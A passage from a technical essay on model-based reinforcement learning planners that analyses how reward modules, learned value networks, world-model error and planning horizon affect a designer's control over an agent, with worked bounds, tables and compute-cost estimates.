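A designer could avoid this by training the module only on encodings of real observations, or by writing it as ordinary code. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, shows a possible drawback. In his small video game, a ship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in the centre earns 20. A hand-written reward function recognises hits by the image of the explosion and is perfectly accurate in the real game.

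Talvitie then gave the agent a world model that predicted each pixel from a patch of the previous image, and made the patch too small to capture the shape of an explosion. In its rollouts, successful shots produced malformed explosions. The perfect reward function didn't recognise them and gave no reward, so planning failed. When Talvitie trained the reward module on the malformed images, paired with the rewards from the real game, the agent did about as well as one with a perfect world model.

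This was a toy problem with a deliberately limited model, and current latent models may fail less crudely. But the same difficulty applies to any reward function defined only on real states, because it has no correct value for a state that could never occur. Long rollouts are likely to contain more of these states.

One compromise would be to keep two versions of the module. People would inspect and edit the first, which scores real states. The planner would use the second, which learns to reproduce those scores from predicted states. The designer can check how far the two diverge by running the same actions in the model and in the environment and comparing the rewards. Talvitie proves that the discounted sum of these differences limits the error in a rollout's predicted return when the environment is deterministic and the actions are chosen without looking at the state. The drawback is that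 edits no longer take effect at once, because the program first has to rescore the stored experience and retrain the planner's version.

### Turner and Gwern on AlphaZero

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who often covers machine learning, have argued about whether a system with these learned parts optimises its reward. Turner is known for claiming that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that training an agent with rewards doesn't by itself make it pursue reward. Gwern objected that planning systems such as AlphaZero are clear exceptions.

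Turner agrees that a system optimises reward if most of its optimisation comes from a search that directly scores outcomes by reward. He denies that AlphaZero works this way. Its training produces a network that evaluates positions, and its search then improves on that network's evaluations. The combined system may therefore pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. This is close to Byrnes's view of planners that evaluate futures with a learned value function.

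Gwern replies that the network is only a cache, a store of answers that saves the search from repeating work. If the search tree grows for long enough, every line ends in a finished game with a true result, and the network's errors no longer matter. He also points out that Go programs that are ahead will give up territory to make the win safer, which makes sense if they are rewarded for winning but not if they value territory for itself.

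Each description is right about the case it covers, and the two largely agree about an unlimited search. They differ on searches that stop early. In the last few moves of an AlphaZero game, many lines of play reach a true result, and Gwern's account fits well. In the opening, hardly any sensible line gets that far, so the network supplies nearly every score. In board games, MuZero's search never uses true results, so only training can correct its network, however large the tree grows.

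KataGo, an AlphaZero-style Go program, can be tested at large but finite search budgets. Its model of the game is exact and its reward, winning, is what its designers intended, so its failures come from its learned evaluations and limited search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find KataGo's weaknesses. This opponent loses to human amateurs, but it lures KataGo into losing a large ring of stones.

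| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 95.7% |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

The first two rows are for a version of KataGo with an added rule against ending the game too early. Gwern has argued that these attacks don't count against planning because systems without planning are even more vulnerable, and the table supports his claim about vulnerability. The errors shrink with more search, but at ten million simulations, far more than KataGo needs to surpass the best human players, they still decide most of these games.

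The theory of tree search is also less reassuring than the word "asymptotically" suggests. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) recall that UCT, the standard form of the method without a learned prior, finds the best move in the limit, but in the worst case the time required grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. They also prove that more search can lead to worse decisions in certain artificial games, even with a perfect evaluator. The proof needs a very large exploration constant, above 8,000 for a search of 1,000 nodes, so it applies to a search that spreads almost evenly. Their experiments suggest that the effect appears in a range of these games, but they don't show that AlphaZero normally behaves this way.

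Gwern also argues that training eventually corrects the network, because its estimates derive from reward. Lin and colleagues found that this correction stalls in one planner, TD-MPC2. Its value network overestimated returns by 15 per cent for a simple hopping robot, 231 per cent for a simulated dog, and 2,159 per cent for the running humanoid with 61 action dimensions. In the harder tasks, the estimates showed no sign of converging to the true returns.

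Lin and colleagues trace this to the planner choosing better actions than the policy prior would. The value network estimates what would happen if the agent followed the prior, but the agent takes the planner's actions. It therefore seldom visits the states to which the prior alone would lead, and doesn't learn that the network overrates them. A simpler agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would visit those states, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate. Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the prior close to the planner's past actions. KataGo's value network has a more reliable training signal, the results of finished games, but only for positions that arise in training. KataGo remained vulnerable even after further training against the attack.

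For a designer, the most important weakness in the cache argument appears when the reward changes. A cache is harmless as long as its answers match the calculation it replaces, but they stop matching after an edit to the reward module. This is why the agent in the corridor waits beside the wrong exit. At the budgets real systems use, Turner's description is safer to design around.

### When the reward module is in control and wrong

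If a designer does manage to put the reward module in control, the agent pursues whatever the module scores highly, including states it scores highly by mistake. A longer horizon lets the agent reach more states with mistakenly high scores.

Imagine that the running humanoid earns 1 per step and that the module has a fault. Beside a wall 20 steps away, it gives 1.5 per step for standing still, which is truly worth nothing. Walking to the wall also earns nothing. The world model is exact, and the value network gives the same estimate to the end of either plan because the humanoid can start running again at once. At γ = 0.99, going to the wall scores higher when

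1.5(γ^20 − γ^H) > 1 − γ^H,

which first happens at H = 79. With a shorter horizon, the detour doesn't pay for itself and the humanoid keeps running. In the corridor, the agent needed a horizon of 78 to obey a corrected reward. Here almost the same horizon makes it act on a faulty one.

A short horizon isn't a complete defence. A humanoid that reached the wall by chance would stay there even with H = 1, since the wall scores 1.5 and running scores 1. And if the value network trains on the module's scores, a single long visit could raise its estimate for the wall to as much as 150, against 100 for running. The network would then steer short-horizon plans towards the wall too.

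Lengthening the horizon amplifies persistent errors in the module much more than independent ones. If the errors were independent from one step to the next, with a typical size of 0.1, they would partly cancel, and the typical error in the total would rise only from 0.17 at H = 3 to 0.71 at H = 300. An error of 0.1 that persists at every step adds up to 0.30 at the shorter horizon and 9.5 at the longer one. A planner that compares thousands of rollouts will tend to select ones with persistent errors, because staying in a state that the module overrates raises a rollout's total score.

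Experiments on learned planners show this only indirectly. The failed searches by He and colleagues relied entirely on predicted rewards, but the results don't show whether the reward predictions or the state predictions were at fault. Evers and colleagues tested a defence in 2026. When their agent recalculates the plans that its policy prior learns from, it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, measured by how much its world models and value networks disagree about a plan. The penalty helped only on tasks where an episode can end early, as when a robot falls, so they left it off for the others. On a walking humanoid, a moderate penalty worked best, and tripling it lost part of the gain.

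This defence does not detect errors in the reward module, which are the ones a designer most needs to catch. The agent has four world models and two value networks to compare, but only one reward module. If all four world models correctly predict that the humanoid will stand by the wall, they will agree even if the reward module scores that outcome too highly. Comparing several reward modules might reveal the error, unless they learned from the same data and made the same mistake. A direct experiment would keep the world model exact, train the reward module on limited data, and lengthen H while recording both the predicted and the true reward. A designer could then use the horizon at which the two begin to diverge to determine how much control that module can safely have.

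Control and correctness therefore need separate tests. A designer can test control by changing the module and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Testing correctness requires judging the outcomes by a standard other than the module itself. KataGo's reward would pass the correctness test, though its learned evaluations still cause it to lose games. The humanoid's module would pass the control test, even though it would send the humanoid to the wall. Some of the learned parts that weaken the module's control also limit the damage from its faults. For example, a policy prior that keeps the search close to familiar behaviour delays the effect of an edit to the module, but it also makes the planner less likely to find the wall.

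## Model error along a rollout, and the horizon that balances it against value error

A longer horizon lets the reward module determine more of the score, but it also means scoring states further into the future, which a learned world model predicts less accurately. The first prediction in a rollout starts from a real observation. Unless the model predicts all the steps in parallel, each later prediction starts from the previous one, so it inherits that prediction's error and adds its own. How fast this compounding error grows largely determines how far a rollout can go before the reward module is scoring events that will never happen.

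### How fast errors grow

The simplest analysis treats an error as something that either happens or doesn't. Suppose that at each step, the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to any event differ by at most ε_m. The largest such difference is called the total variation distance. After t steps, the two distributions over states differ by at most tε_m. The simulation lemma, a standard result, uses this linear growth to limit how far a policy's return in the model can be from its return in reality. With ε_m = 0.01, the limit on the difference between the state distributions is 3 per cent after 3 steps and 69 per cent after 69. A tighter calculation gives 50 per cent after 69 steps, because it counts only the first error in each rollout.

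Total variation suits games and other settings with distinct outcomes. It is a poor measure for robots, because a deterministic model that places a foot a hair's breadth from its true position counts as completely wrong. The distance between the predicted state and the true one is more useful there. Suppose that a single prediction from an exact state is off by at most ε, and that the dynamics multiply the gap between two states by at most L per step when the agent takes the same action in both. After t steps, the gap is at most

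ε (L^t − 1) / (L − 1).

When L = 1, this becomes tε, which is linear again. When L = 0.9, as it might be for a heavily damped joint, the gap never exceeds 10ε. When L = 1.1, the gap can reach about 90ε after 24 steps and 7,200ε after 69.

Some physical systems amplify errors this quickly. For a weight balanced on top of a one-metre rod, a small tilt grows by 10 per cent about every 0.03 seconds. Contact can amplify errors even faster, since a foot that just clears a step soon ends up in a very different place from one that just catches it. A running humanoid combines damped joints, balance and contact, so no single value of L describes it.

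Replanning after every action keeps errors from carrying over from one decision to the next. The robot that pushed a box through clutter corrected for slips this way. Replanning helps much less when the model makes the same error every time. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) gives the example of a model that assumes a pushed object won't roll or slide away. A robot using that model pushes too hard, over-corrects with each new plan, and can eventually drive the object off the surface.

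### Two bounds on the loss from planning

A longer rollout therefore exchanges value error for model error. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, proved a limit on the combined loss. Their agent, LOOP, scores plans in much the same way as TD-MPC. The limit is

J* − J_H ≤ [2 / (1 − γ^H)] · [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v],

where

C = ε_m R_max Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} tγ^t + ε_m H γ^H V_max.

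The symbols have these meanings:

- J* is the expected return of the best possible policy, and J_H is the expected return of the planner.
- ε_m is the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state prediction and the truth.
- ε_v is the largest error in any value estimate.
- ε_p is the return the planner loses because its search misses the best H-step plan in the model.
- R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and V_max is the largest possible value estimate.

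The first part of C covers rewards that the planner predicts for the wrong states. The second part covers the value network's estimate of a wrong final state. The factor of 2 appears because the planner can overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one. The proof assumes the agent carries out all H actions before it plans again, so the loss recurs every H steps, and the factor 1 / (1 − γ^H) sums these losses. The theorem also assumes an exact reward function, so it has no term for errors in the reward module.

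Sikchi and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between model error and value error, which suggests that some middle horizon is best. But the formula usually has no such middle. If V_max takes its natural ceiling of R_max / (1 − γ), the sum simplifies to

C = (1 − γ^H) M, where M = γ ε_m R_max / (1 − γ)².

With a perfect search, the second bracket is then (1 − γ^H) M + γ^H ε_v. This is an average of model error and value error, weighted by the reward share and the value network's share. As H grows, it moves steadily from the value error toward the model error, so it can't have a minimum at an intermediate horizon.

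Multiplying by the factor in front gives a total of 2M + 2γ^H ε_v / (1 − γ^H). The model's contribution doesn't depend on H, because a longer plan contains more model error but the agent makes fewer plans, and the two effects cancel. The value network's contribution falls as H grows, so once the agent uses the flawed model, a longer horizon always tightens the bound. The trade-off in the theorem is therefore between planning with a flawed model and choosing single actions with a perfect one.

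This depends on V_max being at its ceiling. If the value network's outputs could reach only half that ceiling, then with the numbers used below, the bound would be lowest at a horizon of around 300 steps, but only about 3 per cent lower than at an infinite horizon.

Bhardwaj and colleagues proved a similar limit for an agent that minimises costs:

2 · [ γ(1 − γ^{H−1}) / ((1 − γ^H)(1 − γ)) · αH · (c_max − c_min)/2 + γ^H αH / (1 − γ^H) · (V_max − V_min)/2 + α / (1 − γ) + γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H) ].

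Here α bounds both the model's error in predicting the next state and the error in each step's predicted cost. Costs lie between c_min and c_max, values lie between V_min and V_max, and ε is the largest value error. The first term comes from costs predicted for the wrong states, and the second from a value estimate for the wrong final state. The third term is the loss from a cost function that is wrong by α at every step. It corresponds to a faulty reward module and stays the same at every horizon. The last term is the discounted value error.

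This bound does have a best horizon. The table uses γ = 0.99, rewards or costs between 0 and 1, values between 0 and 100, a value error of 10 and a total variation distance of 0.001. That distance corresponds to α = 0.002, because Bhardwaj and colleagues sum the absolute differences in probability, which gives twice the total variation. The middle column assumes that the search loses another 0.1 of return for each step added to the plan.

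| Horizon | Sikchi and colleagues, perfect search | Sikchi and colleagues, search loses 0.1 per step | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 673 | 683 | 674 |
| 10 | 209 | 219 | 210 |
| 30 | 77 | 88 | 80 |
| 69 | 40 | 54 | 48 |
| 115 | 29 | 46 | 43 |
| 150 | 25 | 45 | 44 |
| 300 | 21 | 52 | 64 |

The minimum at about 115 steps in the last column comes from a looser bound on model error. Bhardwaj and colleagues bound the difference between two whole trajectories by αH and then apply that bound to every step, so they treat the first predicted state as no more reliable than the last. Sikchi and colleagues let the error grow from step to step, and with this tighter bound the minimum disappears.

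Neither bound helps much in choosing a horizon. If returns lie between 0 and 100, no policy can lose more than 100, so a bound of 673 at TD-MPC2's horizon of 3 adds no information. Designers also rarely know the errors the formula requires, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out.

### Why practical planners still have a best horizon

In practice, designers find that planners get worse beyond some horizon, often a short one. Sikchi and colleagues tuned LOOP on 12 fixed datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots, with two learning methods for each, and tried horizons of 2, 4 and 10. The best setting used a horizon of 2 in 14 of the 24 cases, 4 in nine and 10 in one. They tuned three other settings at the same time, so the horizon may not explain every choice, but this is not the pattern one would expect from a bound that always favours longer rollouts.

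One cause is imperfect search. Random candidates cover long plans less well, so ε_p grows with the horizon. In the middle column of the table, this alone produces a best horizon of about 150. Bhardwaj and colleagues saw the effect on a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright. They gave the planner the true dynamics and no value network, so neither model error nor value error could be responsible. It still did better at a horizon of 32 than at 64, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising long plans. A designer can reduce this kind of loss by giving the planner more compute for search.

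Amplified error is the other main cause, and extra search doesn't reduce it. A rollout applies a fixed list of actions, so if the predicted humanoid starts to lean a little too far, nothing in the plan corrects it and the lean grows. The value network estimates the reward the agent will get while it keeps reacting to what it observes, so a slight lean that the real agent would correct hardly changes the estimate. Ending the rollout early therefore limits the damage from a small error.

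LOOP's bound does not account for this difference. Its second model term, ε_m H γ^H V_max, assumes that a wrong final state can make the value estimate wrong by the full V_max. That is appropriate for a worst case, such as a model that predicts the wrong side of a cliff edge. Without this term, the bound with a perfect search would be smallest at a horizon of about 185 steps.

### A worked illustration of the best horizon

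A simplified formula shows how the two errors can produce a best horizon. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no experiment has fitted it to a real agent. Suppose that the error in the first predicted reward is ε, that this error grows by a factor of L with each step, and that the value network's error is ε_V. The error in a plan's score is then

E(H) = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} (γL)^t ε + γ^H ε_V.

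The formula leaves out search error and assumes that a slightly wrong final state doesn't affect the value estimate. Going from H to H + 1 adds (γL)^H ε of model error and removes γ^H (1 − γ) ε_V of value error. The discount γ^H appears in both, so it cancels, and the best horizon is where

L^H = (1 − γ) ε_V / ε.

With γ = 0.99, L = 1.1, ε = 0.01 and ε_V = 10, the right-hand side is 10 and the best horizon H is about 24, where the reward share is 21 per cent. The error hardly changes near this horizon, so a designer could also choose 20 or 28.

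| Horizon | Reward share | Error from the model | Error from the value network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.03 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 24 | 21% | 0.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 40 | 33% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 69 | 50% | 40.2 | 5.0 | 45.2 |

Extending the horizon from 24 to 69 steps raises the reward share to one half, but it also raises the error from 8.6 to about 45. This figure is too high because the formula lets errors grow without limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no single prediction can be wrong by more than 1, and the total error at 69 steps would be about 23, still nearly three times the error at the best horizon. The reward module would formally supply half the score, but it would be scoring many states the agent will never reach.

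A more accurate model lengthens the best horizon, but slowly. If ε falls to a tenth of its value, the best horizon rises from 24 to about 48 steps and the reward share rises to 38 per cent. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 24 steps. For the best horizon to reach 69 steps, the model would have to be about 70 times more accurate than in the original example.

How strongly the system amplifies errors matters more. With the other numbers unchanged, the best horizon depends on L as follows:

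| Growth in error per step | Best horizon | Reward share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 | 69% |
| 5% | 47 | 38% |
| 10% | 24 | 21% |
| 20% | 13 | 12% |

When model errors don't grow along the rollout, every added step reduces the total error, so there is no best horizon. A designer can therefore hope for much more control over a slow, stable machine than over one that has to keep its balance.

The same formula shows why the most accurate horizon may not give the reward module control. If the designer improves the value network so that ε_V falls from 10 to 1, the right-hand side drops to 1 and the best horizon drops to zero. The agent's scores become more accurate, but the reward module loses its influence over the choice. A designer who tunes H for performance will keep shortening it as the value network improves.

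A horizon chosen to suit the value network's usual error becomes too short when the designer edits the reward, because the network still reflects the old objective and its error jumps. If that error, ε_V, rose from 1 to 100, the best horizon would go from zero to 48 steps. The designer would need either to lengthen the horizon until the network had retrained or to set it longer than necessary from the start. The second option somewhat reduces everyday accuracy but allows a quicker response to edits.

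### Prediction accuracy and planning success

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a case where picking the world model with the lowest prediction error for long rollouts would have been the wrong choice. Singh, an independent researcher, was reproducing results for LeWorldModel, a latent world model, on its simplest task, TwoRoom. In this task, a point has to reach a goal in an arena with two rooms joined by a door.

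The planner uses the cross-entropy method to choose five blocks of five actions, so it looks 25 frames ahead. It scores each plan by the distance between the plan's final latent state and the encoding of the goal, and carries out the best plan in full before making another. Singh compared three trained models on the same 50 episodes. The table shows the error of a single prediction as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

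| World model | One-step error | Goal 25 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original authors' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For nearby goals, success rose as model error fell, though with 50 episodes the differences among the three models could be due to chance. For distant goals, the least accurate model succeeded far more often than the other two, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models finished further from the goal on average than random actions did, and they tended to overshoot.

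Singh suggests that an accurate model may make some plans look sharply better than others, which leads the planner to pick extreme actions, but did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the two accurate models use the last three frames as input, while the first version uses only one. With one training run per model, the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the extra frames.

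The result is also weak evidence about how far any of these models can predict, because the planner looked 25 frames ahead in every case and only the distance to the goal changed. When the goal was 100 frames away, the planner relied on the latent distance at the end of the plan to account for everything after it, as TD-MPC2 relies on its value network. The failures may have come mostly from that final score rather than from compounding error. They are still good evidence against choosing a model by one-step error alone.

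Two smaller findings by Singh support the same advice. Recalculating the stored statistics in one model's normalisation layers changed its prediction loss by less than 2 per cent but changed the outcome of seven of 50 episodes. The corrected model's error was 0.068 for the varied actions in the training data, which the usual accuracy test would have used, and 0.116 when one action stayed constant through each block, as it does in the planner's plans.

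He and colleagues found a similar weakness in MuZero, whose reward predictions were worse for unfamiliar action sequences. Depth may also have contributed, since the searches that failed completely used longer rollouts than the one that partly worked. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of unfamiliar actions.

There is a theoretical reason to expect both problems together. Sikchi and colleagues extended their theorem to a model whose error is known only for the behaviour that produced its training data. The error at step t then grows with t(ε_m + ε_π), where ε_π measures how far the planned behaviour departs from that earlier behaviour. An unusual plan therefore adds error at every step. Edited rewards often call for unusual plans, so a model may look reliable until the designer changes the reward.

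A more relevant test would run the model for the full horizon on plans the planner chooses, carry out the same actions in the environment, and compare the predicted and actual total rewards. A designer could repeat the test after a trial edit to the reward module. If the two totals diverge after 30 steps, a reward share calculated for 69 steps overstates the module's control.

### Horizons that adapt to model error

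A fixed horizon has to suit every state and every stage of training. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid choosing one by blending the estimates from all horizons up to H:

Q^λ = (1 − λ) Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} λ^h Q_h + λ^H Q_H.

Q_h is the estimate after h predicted steps, and Q_0 is the value network's estimate alone. A λ near 1 favours long rollouts, and a λ near 0 favours the value network. DreamerV3 uses a similar average in training, but here the planner also uses it to choose actions. For constant reward, the reward share is

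λ(1 − γ)[1 − (γλ)^H] / (1 − γλ).

On the cart-and-pole task, the planner used a model in which both masses were half their true values. With H = 64 and γ = 0.99, the agent did poorly when λ was 0.95 or 1, and its performance also began to drop when λ fell below 0.6. The reward share is 47 per cent at λ = 1, 16 per cent at 0.95 and 1.5 per cent at 0.6, so the settings that worked well left most of the score to the value network. The model was deliberately crude and didn't improve with experience, so a good learned model might support a larger reward share.

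The agent also learned faster when λ fell during training. At first the value network is almost random and the model is more reliable, but later the network becomes more reliable than the model. For a robot hand that turns a pen, λ fell to 0.85 over 75,000 steps, with a horizon of 32. If λ starts at 1, the reward module's share falls from 28 to 5 per cent. This schedule is sensible for performance, but it reduces the module's influence just as the agent becomes capable.

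In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) adjust the horizon from state to state because a model can be accurate in some states and poor in others. For instance, a robot's free movement is often much easier to predict than its contact with other objects. Their method, AdaMVE, learns how much error a rollout from each state is likely to accumulate.

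It starts from a bound on the difference between the H-step estimate under the learned model and the same estimate under the true dynamics:

K Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^{t+1} E[W(s_t)].

W(s_t) is the model's one-step prediction error from a real state s_t, and E averages over the states the policy would visit in the real environment. When either the model or the environment is deterministic, W is the average distance between the predicted next state and the real one. K measures how much a small change in a state can affect the estimated value. The sum adds the one-step errors, and K accounts for their amplification, so K can become very large when the dynamics multiply small differences.

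The sum has the same form as a discounted total of rewards, with prediction error in the place of reward. AdaMVE can therefore learn it as a value network would, by bootstrapping from recorded experience:

Ê(s, a, h) ← W(s, a) + γ Ê(s′, a′, h − 1).

Ê(s, a, h) is the expected total error over h steps after action a in state s, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Estimating it needs no extra experience from the environment. The next action a′ can come from the agent's current policy, from old data, or from a cautious rule that assumes the action with the largest error. AdaMVE then takes a weighted average of the estimates for every horizon from 0 to a maximum. The weight on horizon h is proportional to e^{−Ê(s,h)/τ}, where τ controls how sharply the weight falls as the error rises.

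If the expected error is very high, all the weight goes to h = 0, which is the value network alone. If the model is perfect, every horizon gets equal weight, so the average rollout is only half the maximum length. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum of 10 steps, the reward module would supply 4.9 per cent of the score under a perfect model, compared with 9.6 per cent in a plain ten-step rollout.

Xiao and colleagues demonstrate AdaMVE in a maze of four rooms, with a model that is perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning with a fixed horizon diverges. AdaMVE shortens its rollouts around the fourth room and learns better than both the fixed-horizon method and an agent without a model. AdaMVE uses the weighted estimates as training targets for the value network, but a planner could use the same weights to score its plans.

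A simpler version uses several world models and stops a rollout when their predictions disagree too much, as Ni and colleagues do in their long training rollouts. Disagreement is easy to measure, but it misses mistakes that all the models share.

Both kinds of adaptive horizon return control to the value network where the model is uncertain. These are often unfamiliar states where the value network has had little training either, which makes them awkward places to lose the reward module. Lu and colleagues instead lengthen the rollout when the value estimates seem unreliable. Neither rule works well when the model and the value network are both unreliable, since a long rollout would then only give the module bad predictions to score.

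The planner could avoid plans on which its world models disagree, instead of shortening its rollouts. The version of LOOP for fixed datasets averages a plan's scores under several world models and subtracts a multiple of their spread. Sikchi and colleagues got their best results with a nonzero penalty in 19 of 24 cases, though most of the gains were small. The penalty also makes the agent less likely to try unfamiliar plans, including ones that an edited reward would call for.

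If the agent must not break a rule, a designer can also take that rule out of the score and enforce it separately. Another version of LOOP has a separate cost function and rejects any plan whose total cost within the horizon exceeds a limit under any of its models. If too few plans pass, it looks for the lowest-cost plans. A high value estimate can't outweigh the limit, so the rule applies fully even at the horizon of 8 that Sikchi and colleagues used. In two simulated navigation tasks, the agent reached low-cost behaviour sooner and earned more reward than three methods without a world model.

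For the running humanoid, this limit would reject every plan predicted to touch the forbidden strip of floor within eight steps, but it doesn't correct the value network. If the network still assigns a higher value to the far side of the strip, the humanoid may run up to the edge and stay there, much as the agent in the corridor waits beside the wrong exit.

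## What each added step of planning costs, and ways to lower the price

Even with a perfect world model, a longer horizon would take more computation. A sampling planner such as TD-MPC2 calls its world model once for every step of every candidate plan, in every round of the search:

calls per decision = candidates × rounds × H.

Hansen and colleagues normally run TD-MPC2 with 512 candidates and six rounds, which takes 9,216 calls per decision at H = 3 and would take 211,968 at the half-share horizon of 69 steps. The running humanoid uses eight rounds, which raises these figures to 12,288 and 282,624.

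Lengthening a plan from 3 to 69 steps multiplies the calls to the world model and reward module by 23 but the total computation by only about 13, because the planner runs the policy prior and value networks only at the end of each plan. In the base version, the world model and reward module, which run at every step, have about 1.5 million parameters together. The policy prior and value networks have another 3.7 million if the planner uses all five value networks. The reward module accounts for 43 per cent of the parameters used at each step, so replacing it with a few lines of ordinary code would noticeably reduce the computation in long rollouts.

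### Why longer plans need more candidates

These figures keep the number of candidates at 512, which is usually too few for a long plan. The planner carries out only the first action, so it mainly needs to find which first actions lead to high scores. If every action in a plan adds the same amount of independent random variation to the score, the first action accounts for only 1/H of the variation. The planner then needs a number of candidates proportional to H to detect that action's effect equally well, and the total work grows with the square of the horizon. At H = 69, that means about 11,800 candidates and 4.9 million calls.

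The number of plans the planner must try grows much faster if a plan works only when every action is right. If half the possible actions are acceptable at each step, one random plan in 8 succeeds at H = 3, and one in 6 × 10²⁰ at H = 69. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which describes a robot planner built on a large video model, lists this exponential growth among the main obstacles to long-horizon planning. Most tasks fall between these two cases. The planner can also start from its previous plan and the policy prior's proposals, so it rarely has to search the whole space.

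A result in *LeWAM* (2026) may partly reflect this problem. Singh studied LeWorldModel, a latent world model, on Push-T, a task that involves pushing a block to a target position. Planning used the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates and 30 rounds. The success rate was 68.7 per cent when the goal was 25 steps away, 12 per cent at 50 steps and 2.7 per cent at 100. Errors in the world model could also explain the decline.

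With discrete actions, a planner could in principle search every path. If there are b actions at each step and each action has one possible result, a full tree of H steps has b^H paths. Four actions and 69 steps give about 3 × 10⁴¹. If each action can lead to any of m states, the number rises to (bm)^H, and m may be enormous.

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) presents an algorithm that removes the dependence on m. The algorithm draws C sample results for each action instead of listing every possible result. It averages their values, picks the best action, and repeats this at every level of the tree. The tree has about (bC)^H branches, where C depends on the accuracy required but not on the number of states in the environment.

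The computation needed still grows exponentially with H, though the result is sometimes taken to mean that planning in large environments requires little computation. With four actions and ten samples of each, the deepest level has 64,000 states at H = 3 and about 10¹⁶ at H = 10. Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner that learns about the environment only by sampling from a simulator needs exponentially many calls in the worst case. This can happen when the only reward is at the end of one long path, because nothing along the other paths indicates where it is.

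Sparse sampling assigns zero to the end of every branch and makes the horizon H long enough that the missing rewards don't matter, so it doesn't need a value network. The reward module then supplies the whole score, but at γ = 0.99 the planner has to search about 300 steps ahead to cover 95 per cent of the discounted future. No exponential search can go that deep, so practical planners use learned proposals or learned values to narrow the search.

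### Steps that wait for each other

A robot has to wait for its planner, so latency, the time from observation to action, matters as well as total computation. A graphics card can evaluate hundreds of candidates at once, but an ordinary world model has to predict the steps of a rollout in order, and each round of the search needs the previous round's scores. TD-MPC2 therefore makes 18 world-model predictions in sequence at H = 3, and would make 414 at H = 69. Monte Carlo tree search has a similar delay because each simulation normally uses averages that earlier ones have updated.

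Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) found in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* that the number of candidates has little effect on latency in a small model. On the DeepMind Control Suite, reducing TD-MPC2's candidates from 512 to 64 made each decision only 1.5 per cent faster, but cut the average return from 820 to 639. Until the graphics card is fully used, a designer can add candidates with almost no extra delay, while each extra planning step makes decisions slower.

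Hansen and colleagues timed the original TD-MPC on an RTX 3090 graphics card at about 12 milliseconds per decision for H = 1 and 20 for H = 5, which suggests roughly 10 milliseconds of fixed time plus 2 for each step. At that rate, a decision would take about 150 milliseconds at H = 69 and 610 at H = 300, even if the number of candidates stayed the same.

Hansen and colleagues consider 20 milliseconds per decision, or 50 decisions a second, fast enough for many manipulation and navigation tasks and for some walking robots. The two-armed robot in *JEPA Policy* (2026) needed only ten actions a second. If planning takes too long, the robot acts on a plan for a situation that has already changed.

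The next table gives the longest horizon that fits each control rate, assuming each decision takes roughly 10 + 2H milliseconds. The discount per second is the same in every row and corresponds to γ = 0.99 at 50 decisions a second.

| Decisions per second | Longest horizon | Time covered by the plan | Reward share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 steps | 0.1 s | 4.9% |
| 25 | 15 steps | 0.6 s | 26% |
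| 10 | 45 steps | 4.5 s | 90% |

Slower control extends the planning horizon in two ways, because the planner has time for more steps and each step covers more of the future. A slow-moving robot arm can use this, but a humanoid that would fall over between decisions can't. The table's figures also depend on the world model predicting a long step as accurately as a short one, and on the search not needing more candidates.

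### Measured times for larger models

Most world models that work from images are much slower than TD-MPC. *V-JEPA 2* reports times on an RTX 4090 for V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts compressed features of the next video frame, and for a version of Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video. *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) compares TD-MPC on a laptop with PETS, an older planner that has no value network. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the time for LeWorldModel.

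| Planner | Graphics card | Candidates × rounds | Horizon | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC | RTX 3090 | 512 × 6 | 5 | 20 ms |
| TD-MPC | RTX 4060 (laptop) | 100 × 3 | 5 | 14.7 ms |
| PETS | RTX 4060 (laptop) | 350 × 5 | 15 | 578 ms |
| LeWorldModel | A100 | 300 × 30 | 10 blocks of 5 actions | 1,235 ms |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | RTX 4090 | 800 × 10 | 1 | 16 s |
| Cosmos | RTX 4090 | 80 × 10 | 1 | 4 min |

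The tasks, image sizes and hardware differ, so the table shows orders of magnitude rather than a ranking. Feng and colleagues also leave out the time to encode the camera images.

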